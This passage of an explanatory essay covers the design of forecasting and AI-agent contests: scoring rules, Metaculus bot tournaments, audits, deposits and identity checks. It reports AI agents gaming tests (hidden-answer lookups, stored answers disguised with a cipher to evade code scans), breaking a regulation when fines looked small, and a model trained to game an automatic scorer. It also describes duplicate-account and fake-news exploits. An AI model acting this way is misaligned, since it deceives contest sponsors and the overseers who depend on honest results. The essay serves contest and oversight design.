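People do exploit this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf's explanation of how he won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He modeled the games, then modeled what his competitors were likely to submit, and searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. An operator could have an agent run the same search.

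Asking more questions makes gambling less tempting, because one lucky gamble counts for less. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 rivals. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported them honestly and 17.3% when it distorted two answers. Once a tournament had about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less. But in another simulation, with 30 questions and 100 contestants, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some less accurate forecasters did so about 15% of the time.

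### Drawing lots on every question

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no competition with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a rule can produce only a limited number of results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. They therefore add chance:

1. When a question is settled, give each forecast a score of one minus its Brier penalty.
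2. Start each of the *n* contestants with a 1/*n* chance of winning that question. Add 1/*n* times the difference between its score and the average score of the others.
3. Draw the question's winner using these chances, which always add up to one.
4. After the last question, give the prize to whoever has won the most draws, and settle ties by lot.

If nine of the ten forecasters who believe 70% report honestly and one reports 100%, the exaggerator's chance of winning the draw is 10.9% when the event happens and 4.9% when it doesn't. Weighted by the 70% belief, that averages 9.1%, compared with 10% for an honest report.

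A contestant's chance of winning rises linearly with its own score, and its report has no effect on the scores subtracted from it. It therefore has the best chance when its expected score is highest, which under the Brier rule happens when it reports what it believes. Giving out lottery tickets in proportion to scores doesn't reward honesty in the same way, because the total number of tickets depends on the outcome. For example, with two contestants and a rival who reports 70%, a contestant who also believes 70% would do best to report about 62.5%.

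The proof for several questions assumes that contestants regard the questions as independent, meaning that learning about one wouldn't change their view of another. Suppose instead that ten questions all depend on the same election. Winning a draw matters only if the final count is close. If one election result would make the count close and the other would make it hopeless, a contestant should forecast as if the first result will happen.

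When questions are linked, the sponsor can choose one at random and give the whole prize to the winner of that question's draw. Contestants then do best by forecasting honestly, however closely the questions are linked, but even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/*n* chance of winning among *n* contestants, or 20% among ten.

Independent questions can improve the best contestant's odds, but luck still matters a great deal. Suppose ten contestants answer 300 questions, and the best averages a score of 0.85 while the others average 0.80. The best contestant can expect to win about 31.5 questions and each rival about 29.8, but luck typically moves each total by about five. By a normal approximation, the best contestant has only about a 16% chance of taking the prize. Such low odds also give operators little reason to spend money on a better agent.

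A sponsor willing to pay everyone can skip the draws and divide the money in the same proportions. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) devised a payment rule of this kind, which Witkowski and colleagues adapted. If ten contestants share $10,000, each gets between nothing and $2,000, and the total never changes. The exaggerator in the example would expect $910 instead of $1,000. But each account gets its own share, so an operator with extra accounts would collect more.

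### How many questions each method needs

Frongillo and colleagues recalculated how many questions the lottery needs to pick a good forecaster. For *n* contestants, the number grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*, rather than *n*² log *n* as Witkowski and colleagues had found. They then proposed using Multiplicative Weights, a standard method from machine learning, which needs a number proportional only to log *n*. It adds up each contestant's scores and draws a single winner with odds proportional to

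exp(*η* · total score)

A large *η* gives contestants a reason to exaggerate because it favors the highest total. A small *η* removes most of that reason by making the odds of winning nearly equal. The method is only approximately honest, meaning that a contestant always has a better option than a report more than 4*η* from its belief.

The table applies the formulas of Frongillo and colleagues to a sponsor who wants a 95% chance of picking a contestant whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best contestant's. Accuracy here is one minus the average squared distance from the true probabilities. With Multiplicative Weights, *η* is then 0.0025, which keeps reports within one percentage point of what contestants believe.

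| Contestants | Lottery on each question | Multiplicative Weights | Highest score, if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 440,000 | 170,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 million | 210,000 | 2,000 |

These numbers are enough even in the worst case, so a real contest may need far fewer. But the standard is loose, since someone who misses every true probability by 31 points would count as nearly as good as a perfect forecaster. Kaggle's basketball contest had 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 questions, far fewer questions than either guarantee requires. Multiplicative Weights is more practical for machine-learning contests, where each item in a large test set counts as a question.

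Both methods assume that the questions are independent. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that the problem of correlated events partly goes away if contestants see each outcome before they forecast the next event, because they can then take that outcome into account.

### Bots on Metaculus

Metaculus (2026) runs three tournaments a year for AI agents that research questions and submit forecasts. Each offers $50,000 and has 300 to 500 questions. A smaller series called MiniBench pays $1,000 every two weeks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate much of the computing, so an operator can put in serious effort without spending much.

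Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* bars human involvement in the forecasts and requires a comment explaining each one. Operators must let Metaculus inspect their code, and each user may enter only one bot for prizes. An earlier set of Metaculus rules suggested testing bots only on closed questions, because an operator who previewed a forecast on an open question could adjust the bot until it gave the answer they wanted.

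These rules limit the number of bots per person, but they allow two strangers to enter nearly identical bots. Metaculus even supplies a template and encourages newcomers to build on other people's work.

Metaculus also uses a proper rule, scoring a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It then subtracts the average score of the other contestants and multiplies by 100 to get a Peer score. A skipped question counts as zero. Each bot's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of its total Peer score, and a bot with a negative total gets nothing.

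According to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*, Metaculus squares forecasters' total scores because paying in proportion to the totals would have spread the money too thinly. When Metaculus applied the squared formula to past tournaments, the best forecaster got 21% of the money on average and the top ten got 73%. Someone who joins a tournament halfway through gets about a quarter of what they would have earned by joining at the start.

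Squaring also rewards risk-taking, but mostly by weak contestants. Suppose a gamble on one question lowers a bot's expected total by five points, because the forecast isn't honest, and has equal chances of leaving the bot 100 points above or below that expected total. For a leader with 5,000 points, the gamble lowers the expected squared total by about 0.2%. A bot with 100 points ends up with either 195 or −5, which raises its expected squared total by about 90%. Metaculus describes its method as "essentially proper" for a large number of independent questions, which seems right for contestants near the top. Bots near the bottom have little money at stake, though a rule against paying prizes below $50 gives them another reason to gamble.

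In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, according to Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals.

| | Bot team's average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
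| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The professionals won by a margin that could easily be due to chance. They did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team helped only up to a point, and the combined forecast of all 173 bots was clearly worse than that of the best ten. The most successful of Metaculus's own bots used GPT-5.1, which newer models have replaced, so bots can probably do better now than these results suggest.

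### Easy questions, copied forecasts and opposite bets

A contestant judged on their average Brier penalty can lower it by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen proved that someone with an average of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even when they know that probability exactly. An event with a 30% chance, for example, carries an expected penalty of at least 0.21, which would raise the average.

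Ranking by total Peer score largely solves this. A question that everyone finds easy adds nothing to anyone's total, and a bot that skips questions gives up the points it could have earned. In the spring tournament, one bot's average would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st.

Total scores can also tempt entrants to copy the crowd on every question, because the combined forecast of many people usually beats most of their individual forecasts. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, that combined forecast would have come second among the bots in the last quarter of 2024, when second prize was $4,477. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast at first. In its bot tournaments, it normally scores the forecast a bot has in place when the crowd's forecast is revealed, so copying it afterwards earns nothing.

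Contestants also have a reason to keep useful information to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. These forecasters were human, and one reported deliberately commenting less in tournaments with cash prizes. Requiring bots to explain their forecasts helps the organizers, but it helps rivals only if the explanations are public. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest paying a group for its joint accuracy, so that members gain by sharing what they know.

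An operator with several bots can profit by making them disagree. In the one-question contest for $10,000, an operator with two of the ten bots could have one report 100% and the other 0%. If the eight rivals report 70%, one of the operator's bots is certain to win. Covering every combination of answers takes 32 bots for five independent questions and 1,024 for ten. But if all ten questions depend on the same election, two bots may be enough.

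An operator can also use extra accounts to make bad forecasts on purpose. Suppose the operator's bot and one rival both give 70% to an event that happens, and nobody else has answered. Both have a Peer score of zero. If the operator adds a second account that gave the event only 1%, both scores rise to about 212. The bot gains no lead over that rival, but it gains a large one over everyone who skipped the question. Metaculus (2025) disqualifies anyone who enters a competition more than once and voids all their entries. This deters both schemes if Metaculus can tell who owns each account.

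### Changing the event or the evidence

A proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts, including forecasts of events that the contestant has caused. If the question is whether a small software project will get 1,000 new followers by Friday, an operator can forecast 100% and buy the followers. If the chance was even beforehand, this cuts the expected penalty under the Brier rule from 0.25 to zero, and the forecast is still honest. Sponsors should therefore avoid questions whose outcome a contestant could determine by spending less than the prize is worth. Questions about interest rates, which few operators can move, are safer than questions that many could decide by editing a web page or placing an order.

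It is often easier to mislead the other forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen describe fake polls that have confused bettors on PredictIt, a prediction market. One of their examples, published in 2017 under the name Delphi Analytica, showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. The day after the poll appeared, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70. Anyone who had bet against her beforehand could have made up to 15 cents a share. Delphi Analytica denied trying to move the market.

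A fake poll works in a ranked tournament too, because a contestant gains when its rivals' forecasts get worse. Those bettors were people, but bots that collect news automatically could be just as vulnerable. If many bots use the same news service, one false report could mislead them all.

### Who decides what happened

Someone still has to decide whether an event satisfies the wording of the question. One question in the spring tournament asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a share offering before 15 March 2026. If a newspaper had reported on 14 March that a confidential draft existed, whether that counted would have depended on the question's detailed terms, and contestants on both sides would have had money at stake.

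A single ruling by the organizers can change who wins. GreeneiBot2 finished first in the spring with 5,442 points, 149 ahead of the runner-up. A bot that gives an event 95% when its rivals all say 50% gains 64 points if the organizers rule that the event happened and loses 230 if they rule that it didn't, a difference of 294 points. The operators of the two leading bots would each have a strong reason to argue over such a ruling.

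Metaculus decides every question at its sole discretion and doesn't score questions that it annuls. If it later changes a decision, it generally leaves the announced prizes as they are. This lets it pay winners without waiting for possible objections, but an honest operator can permanently lose a prize if Metaculus's first decision was wrong. Metaculus also bars its employees and their immediate families from competing, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

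MiniBench writes and settles questions automatically, and Metaculus expects slightly noisier results. Contestants then have to predict how the automatic judge will settle a question as well as what will happen. If the judge gets 2% of questions wrong, the best forecast for an event that is certain to happen is 98%, because a forecast of 99.9% loses too many points when the judge makes a mistake. An operator who learns which web pages the judge reads could also try to change them. A sponsor can make this harder by naming a source for each question that contestants can't edit, and by stating in advance what will happen if that source publishes nothing or later issues a correction.

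## Audits, deposits and identity

No sponsor can find every loophole beforehand, so the rules also have to leave cheaters worse off on average. Audits and deposits deter an operator only if the chance of getting caught is high enough and the operator can't re-enter under a new name.

### When cheating pays

The earlier audit calculation for two contestants extends to a field of any size. Suppose that cheating raises an entrant's chance of winning a prize *W* from *a* to *b*. The sponsor detects a cheat with probability *p*, and the cheat then loses the prize and a deposit *D*. An honest entrant wins *aW* on average, while a cheat can expect

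(1 − *p*) · *bW* − *pD*

Cheating pays if this is more than *aW*, which means

*p* < (*b* − *a*)*W* / (*bW* + *D*)

In the $10,000 contest with ten equal agents, *a* is 0.1. If an exploit raises the chance of winning to 0.6, the sponsor has to detect 83% of cheats to make the exploit unprofitable when there is no deposit, but only 31% when there is a $10,000 deposit.

If auditors miss some cheating, the chance of detection is lower than the chance of an audit. If they spot 60% of the cheats they examine, a sponsor using the $10,000 deposit has to audit about 52% of entries. Rewards for informers can also raise *p*.

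Making the exploit less useful helps too. If better hidden tests cut *b* from 0.6 to 0.2, the sponsor needs to detect only 50% of cheats without a deposit and 8% with one.

All of this assumes that operators know *p*, which even the sponsor can only estimate. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents, recommends deposits three times what its own formula requires, partly to allow for errors in such estimates.

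### Auditing only the winner

A sponsor can save work by auditing only the entry that is about to win. A cheat who loses then gets the deposit back, so cheating pays if

*p* < (*b* − *a*)*W* / (*b* · (*W* + *D*))

| Deposit | Detection needed, every entry open to audit | Detection needed, only the winner audited |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 83% | 83% |
| $1,000 | 71% | 76% |
| $5,000 | 45% | 56% |
| $10,000 | 31% | 42% |
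| $20,000 | 19% | 28% |

With the $10,000 deposit, the required detection rate rises from 31% to 42%. But if audits never missed a cheat, the sponsor would check an average of 0.4 entries per contest instead of three. In practice it can audit every winner and spend more time on each. If it disqualifies a winner, it must also audit the runner-up, who may have used the same exploit.

Auditing only winners fails when even a careful audit usually misses cheating. If an audit catches 40% of cheats, a $10,000 deposit is not quite enough to deter cheating when only winners are audited, but it would be enough if all ten entries were audited the same way.

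Entrants can also learn to avoid whatever triggers an audit. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), AI models chose among ready-made reports, some truthful and some not. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, the models mostly left information out if the chance of an audit depended on the report, and mostly told the truth if it didn't. In a simulation of 600 cases, a minimum audit rate of 10%, applied regardless of the report, led to truthful reporting 98.4% of the time. A sponsor who audits winners can add a few random audits, so that entrants who cheat to finish second also risk being caught.

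### Paying the prize later

Some cheating is found only when the sponsor tries to use the winning entry. Vice's *Kaggle Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes a contest among people to help the website PetFinder.my. Nine months after it closed, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, volunteered to build the winning programs into the site. He discovered that the BestPetting team had obtained the test data and concealed answers in its code. The team had used only some of the answers, to keep its score realistic.

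Suppose a first audit of the winner catches half of all cheats, and later use of the program exposes half of the rest. If the sponsor pays the prize and returns the deposit right after the first audit, only that audit deters cheating, and the exploit in the example is profitable unless the deposit exceeds about $6,700. If the sponsor holds both the prize and the deposit until the program has been through this later use, detection rises to 75% and a deposit of about $1,100 is enough.

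Delaying a $10,000 prize by nine months costs an honest winner $750 at 10% annual interest. The sponsor can add interest to the prize or advance enough to cover the winner's computing bill, though it may never recover an advance from a winner who cheated.

### False accusations

Auditors also accuse some honest entrants. Suppose 5% of honest entries look manipulated in an audit. With a $10,000 deposit and an audit of every entry, an honest entrant's average gain falls from $1,000 to $450 before subtracting computing costs. If the sponsor audits only the winner, the average gain falls to $900, because honest losers are never accused. False alarms also mean that a sponsor who audits every entry has to detect 35% of cheats, instead of 31%, to keep cheating from being more profitable than honesty.

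If few entrants cheat, most accusations may be wrong. Suppose five of 100 entries are manipulated, and audits catch 80% of these but also flag 5% of the honest ones. The sponsor then accuses about four cheats and five honest entrants.

When Kouremetis audited security agents for the firm Dreadnode, an AI judge overlooked cheating in logs of more than 100 messages. A pattern-matching program was better at finding suspicious commands, but it also flagged legitimate attacks. For example, a command to read the secret text that proves a solution is cheating if the agent runs it on its own machine, but can be part of an honest attack on the target. The AI judge reconsidered such cases in context, and a person decided those that remained in dispute.

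A pattern match should lead to a closer check, not to a penalty. The sponsor should withhold a deposit only if someone else can reproduce the evidence. The sponsor also shouldn't profit from an accusation, so forfeited deposits could go to a charity named in the rules. Sharing the money among rivals would give them a reason to accuse one another.

### Why bans are weak when names are cheap

A ban works like a deposit because a banned operator loses future winnings. If an operator expects to earn $300 from each of 12 contests a year, a one-year ban costs $3,600. But if a new account costs $5 and sponsors treat it like any other, the ban costs only $5.

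Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied the harm to a community when its members can easily change names. In their model, players meet at random, and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Everyone can see what each name has done before. If names are permanent, players can punish whoever misbehaved in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates, but if new names are free, a player can misbehave and return as a newcomer.

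The community can respond by treating newcomers worse. In the model, established players sometimes take advantage of them. This gives players a reason to keep a good name, but it also hurts honest newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, the community loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes.

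A contest could require new operators to post a larger deposit or wait longer for the prize. This gives operators a reason to keep their account's record clean, but it also burdens honest beginners.

*AgentValve* (2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities for AI agents in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. According to *Anduin* (2026), operators can also fake an agent's record by moving money in a loop among their own accounts to make the agent look popular.

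Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that a good reputation brings in more business, which also increases what an agent can take before abandoning its name. A sponsor offering a $100,000 prize therefore shouldn't waive the deposit for an operator whose clean record, even if genuine, comes from $500 contests.

### Tying an agent to an operator

A sponsor needs to know which person or firm will lose money if an agent cheats. The sponsor can check an identity document or company registration, require a payment account in the same name and allow one entry per owner. A digital wallet alone isn't enough, because one person can open many. Requiring proof of work at registration means each account takes slightly more computation to create, but it doesn't identify the owner.

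Checking who owns an account only when a prize is due takes less work, but it misses most duplicate entries. An operator with ten accounts in friends' names can have the winning friend show a passport, and the sponsor never checks the nine losing accounts.

Requiring a deposit on every entry makes entering duplicates much riskier. The operator who entered ten copies of its agent in the $10,000 contest won about $5,260 on average. If the sponsor only voids the ten entries when it discovers they are connected, it would have to catch 81% of such operators to make the scheme unprofitable. If it also keeps a $10,000 deposit on each entry, catching 4% is enough, because the operator has $100,000 at stake.

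Unlike Code4rena's formula, a deposit doesn't reduce what two honest strangers earn for similar work. But similar code is weak evidence of a common owner when many operators use the same models, so the sponsor should look for shared payment accounts or computers before keeping anyone's deposit.

Some operators have good reasons to compete anonymously. A company, for example, may not want customers to see it lose. Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted intermediary give each person a single identifier for each community. The intermediary checks the person's real identity, then digitally signs a new name without seeing it. Other people can verify the signature but can't tell who holds the name. A sponsor could use this to enforce one entry per owner, although it wouldn't stop people from lending their identities.

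### Who can't afford a deposit

A student may be unable to put up a $10,000 deposit for a one in ten chance of winning the same amount. Even someone who can borrow the money at 10% pays $750 in interest over nine months, which is most of an honest entrant's expected winnings. In one high-risk setting in *AgentCity*, an honest agent must lock up $324,000, which costs it about $89 a day.

*AgentCity* suggests that operators with little capital could pool their deposits. But if ten members share every loss equally, a member who cheats pays only a tenth of the penalty. The pool would need to charge the cheater the full penalty or monitor its members.

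Friedman and Resnick found a similar problem with entry fees when some players are much richer than others. The best fee often keeps some players out and still fails to deter the richest from misbehaving. They mention refundable bonds as an alternative but note that someone has to decide who forfeits them. In an ordinary contest, the sponsor can do this.

Withholding the prize excludes fewer people than requiring a deposit because nobody has to pay in advance. A university could also guarantee a student's deposit, though this doesn't help people without such connections.

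### Numerai's stakes and a Bittensor contest

Numerai, a hedge fund, runs tournaments for market predictions. According to Numerai's *Staking*, entrants can lock up the company's cryptocurrency on a model during the scoring period, and the company can add to this stake or destroy part of it, depending on the model's scores. Numerai (2026) has also released tools that let AI agents run the whole research process.

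These descriptions of the rules come from the organizer and don't show that the rules prevent cheating. The stake penalizes bad scores, so nobody has to prove misconduct, and an operator who submits 100 poor models with stakes can lose money on each. But an honest entrant can also lose money through bad luck, and an operator with an exploit that raises its scores would have a reason to stake more.

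ORO pays for the best shopping agent in a contest on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that hosts contests for AI systems. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* reports that agents that didn't shop at all dominated the leaderboard within weeks. They matched each question to a stored product number and scored over 90%. When ORO began scanning the agents' code for answers, some entrants disguised the product numbers with a simple cipher.

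Schilbe concluded that detection alone would never keep up. ORO now uses its public problems only for a qualifying round and decides the winner on hidden ones, where stored answers are useless. In the audit formula, this lowers *b* instead of raising *p*. A separate AI model also marks down agents whose logs show little reasoning, but an operator could have an agent write convincing reasoning around a stored answer. Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that scored well in qualifying also did well on the hidden problems. This is the organizer's own account, and it includes no figures for how much cheating remains.

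### Whether penalties change what agents do

An agent has no deposit to lose, so a penalty can affect it only through its instructions, its experience during the task or its training. The table includes the two sets of instructions already described from Kouremetis's security tests and adds a plain ban.

| | No warning | Plain ban | Detailed ban with threat of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
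| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Tasks solved honestly | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The middle column leaves out one model whose run failed. Warnings reduced cheating without reducing honest solutions, but the harshest one changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much the threat mattered. With that warning, runs in which agents looked for answers online fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which they searched the test system for answers rose from 15 to 20.

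In a July summary, Kouremetis reported increases in cheating for four models. According to the full paper, those increases could easily be due to chance, because each model tried each task only once per condition.

Mentioning a small fine can make an agent less likely to obey a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier for a company under a regulation that required certified suppliers. Complying cost at least $2,400 extra. With no fine mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time. A likely fine of $7,200 restored full compliance.

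Nine of the 12 models still complied at least 84% of the time when the fine was small. But Gemini 3 Flash apparently treated the fine as a business cost and chose the cheapest option for the company. An operator should therefore forbid cheating outright, without telling the agent the size of the deposit and the odds of an audit. Telling the agent that someone else was caught may also help. When the regulation was worded less strictly, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%.

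Being penalized didn't deter the agents in *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026). Ten models competed for points by choosing memes to post in a simulated online community. The instructions warned that moderators might remove harmful posts, and each removal cost points. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one.

Some of this gap would appear even if removals had no effect, because models that post more harmful memes also have more removed. By a rough calculation from the tournament results, this accounts for about five of the 29 percentage points. Agents in the upper and lower halves of the standings chose harmful memes about equally often, so falling behind doesn't explain the rest. The harmful choice had a lower expected value in every case, so a penalty can make cheating unprofitable without stopping an agent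 that misjudges the odds. The models were older, and posting memes is very different from writing programs.

Letting agents fine one another may not help either. In experiments with people, such fines are a standard way to increase contributions to a shared pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such increase among language models of any size it tested.

Training is different because penalties can change the model itself. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small model to get high scores from an automatic scorer and used a more reliable scorer to audit some of its answers. When 20% of answers were audited, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 71.4% of the time. When 2% were audited and fines were ten times as large, which kept the average fine the same, they preferred them 67.2%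 of the time, barely above the 66.6% without audits. An operator or AI company could use this method, but a contest sponsor doesn't train the agents that enter.

Fines in a contest therefore have to influence the agent through its operator. Suppose an agent cheats in 33% of its entries without its operator's knowledge, and audits catch half of these. If the operator forfeits a $10,000 deposit each time an audit catches cheating, it loses an average of $1,650 per entry. If better instructions cut the cheating rate to 8.5%, the average loss falls to $425, so the operator has a reason to spend up to $1,225 per entry on writing those instructions and reading the agent's logs.

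The operator must be able to notice when the agent cheats and correct it. An operator who rents a finished agent and sees only its answers can do neither. The sponsor can help by requiring complete logs, explaining which rule an entry broke, and giving the operator time to withdraw a suspicious entry before the deadline without losing the deposit.

The published rules also need to match the software that enforces them. AITRAP is an arena where AI agents earn credits for reasoning. Its organizers announced a tenfold reward for certain contributions, but Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, found that the code typically paid 2.85 times the base amount, and only under four conditions. Lei Zhenbing, the study's first author, created and runs the platform, so the study isn't an independent audit.
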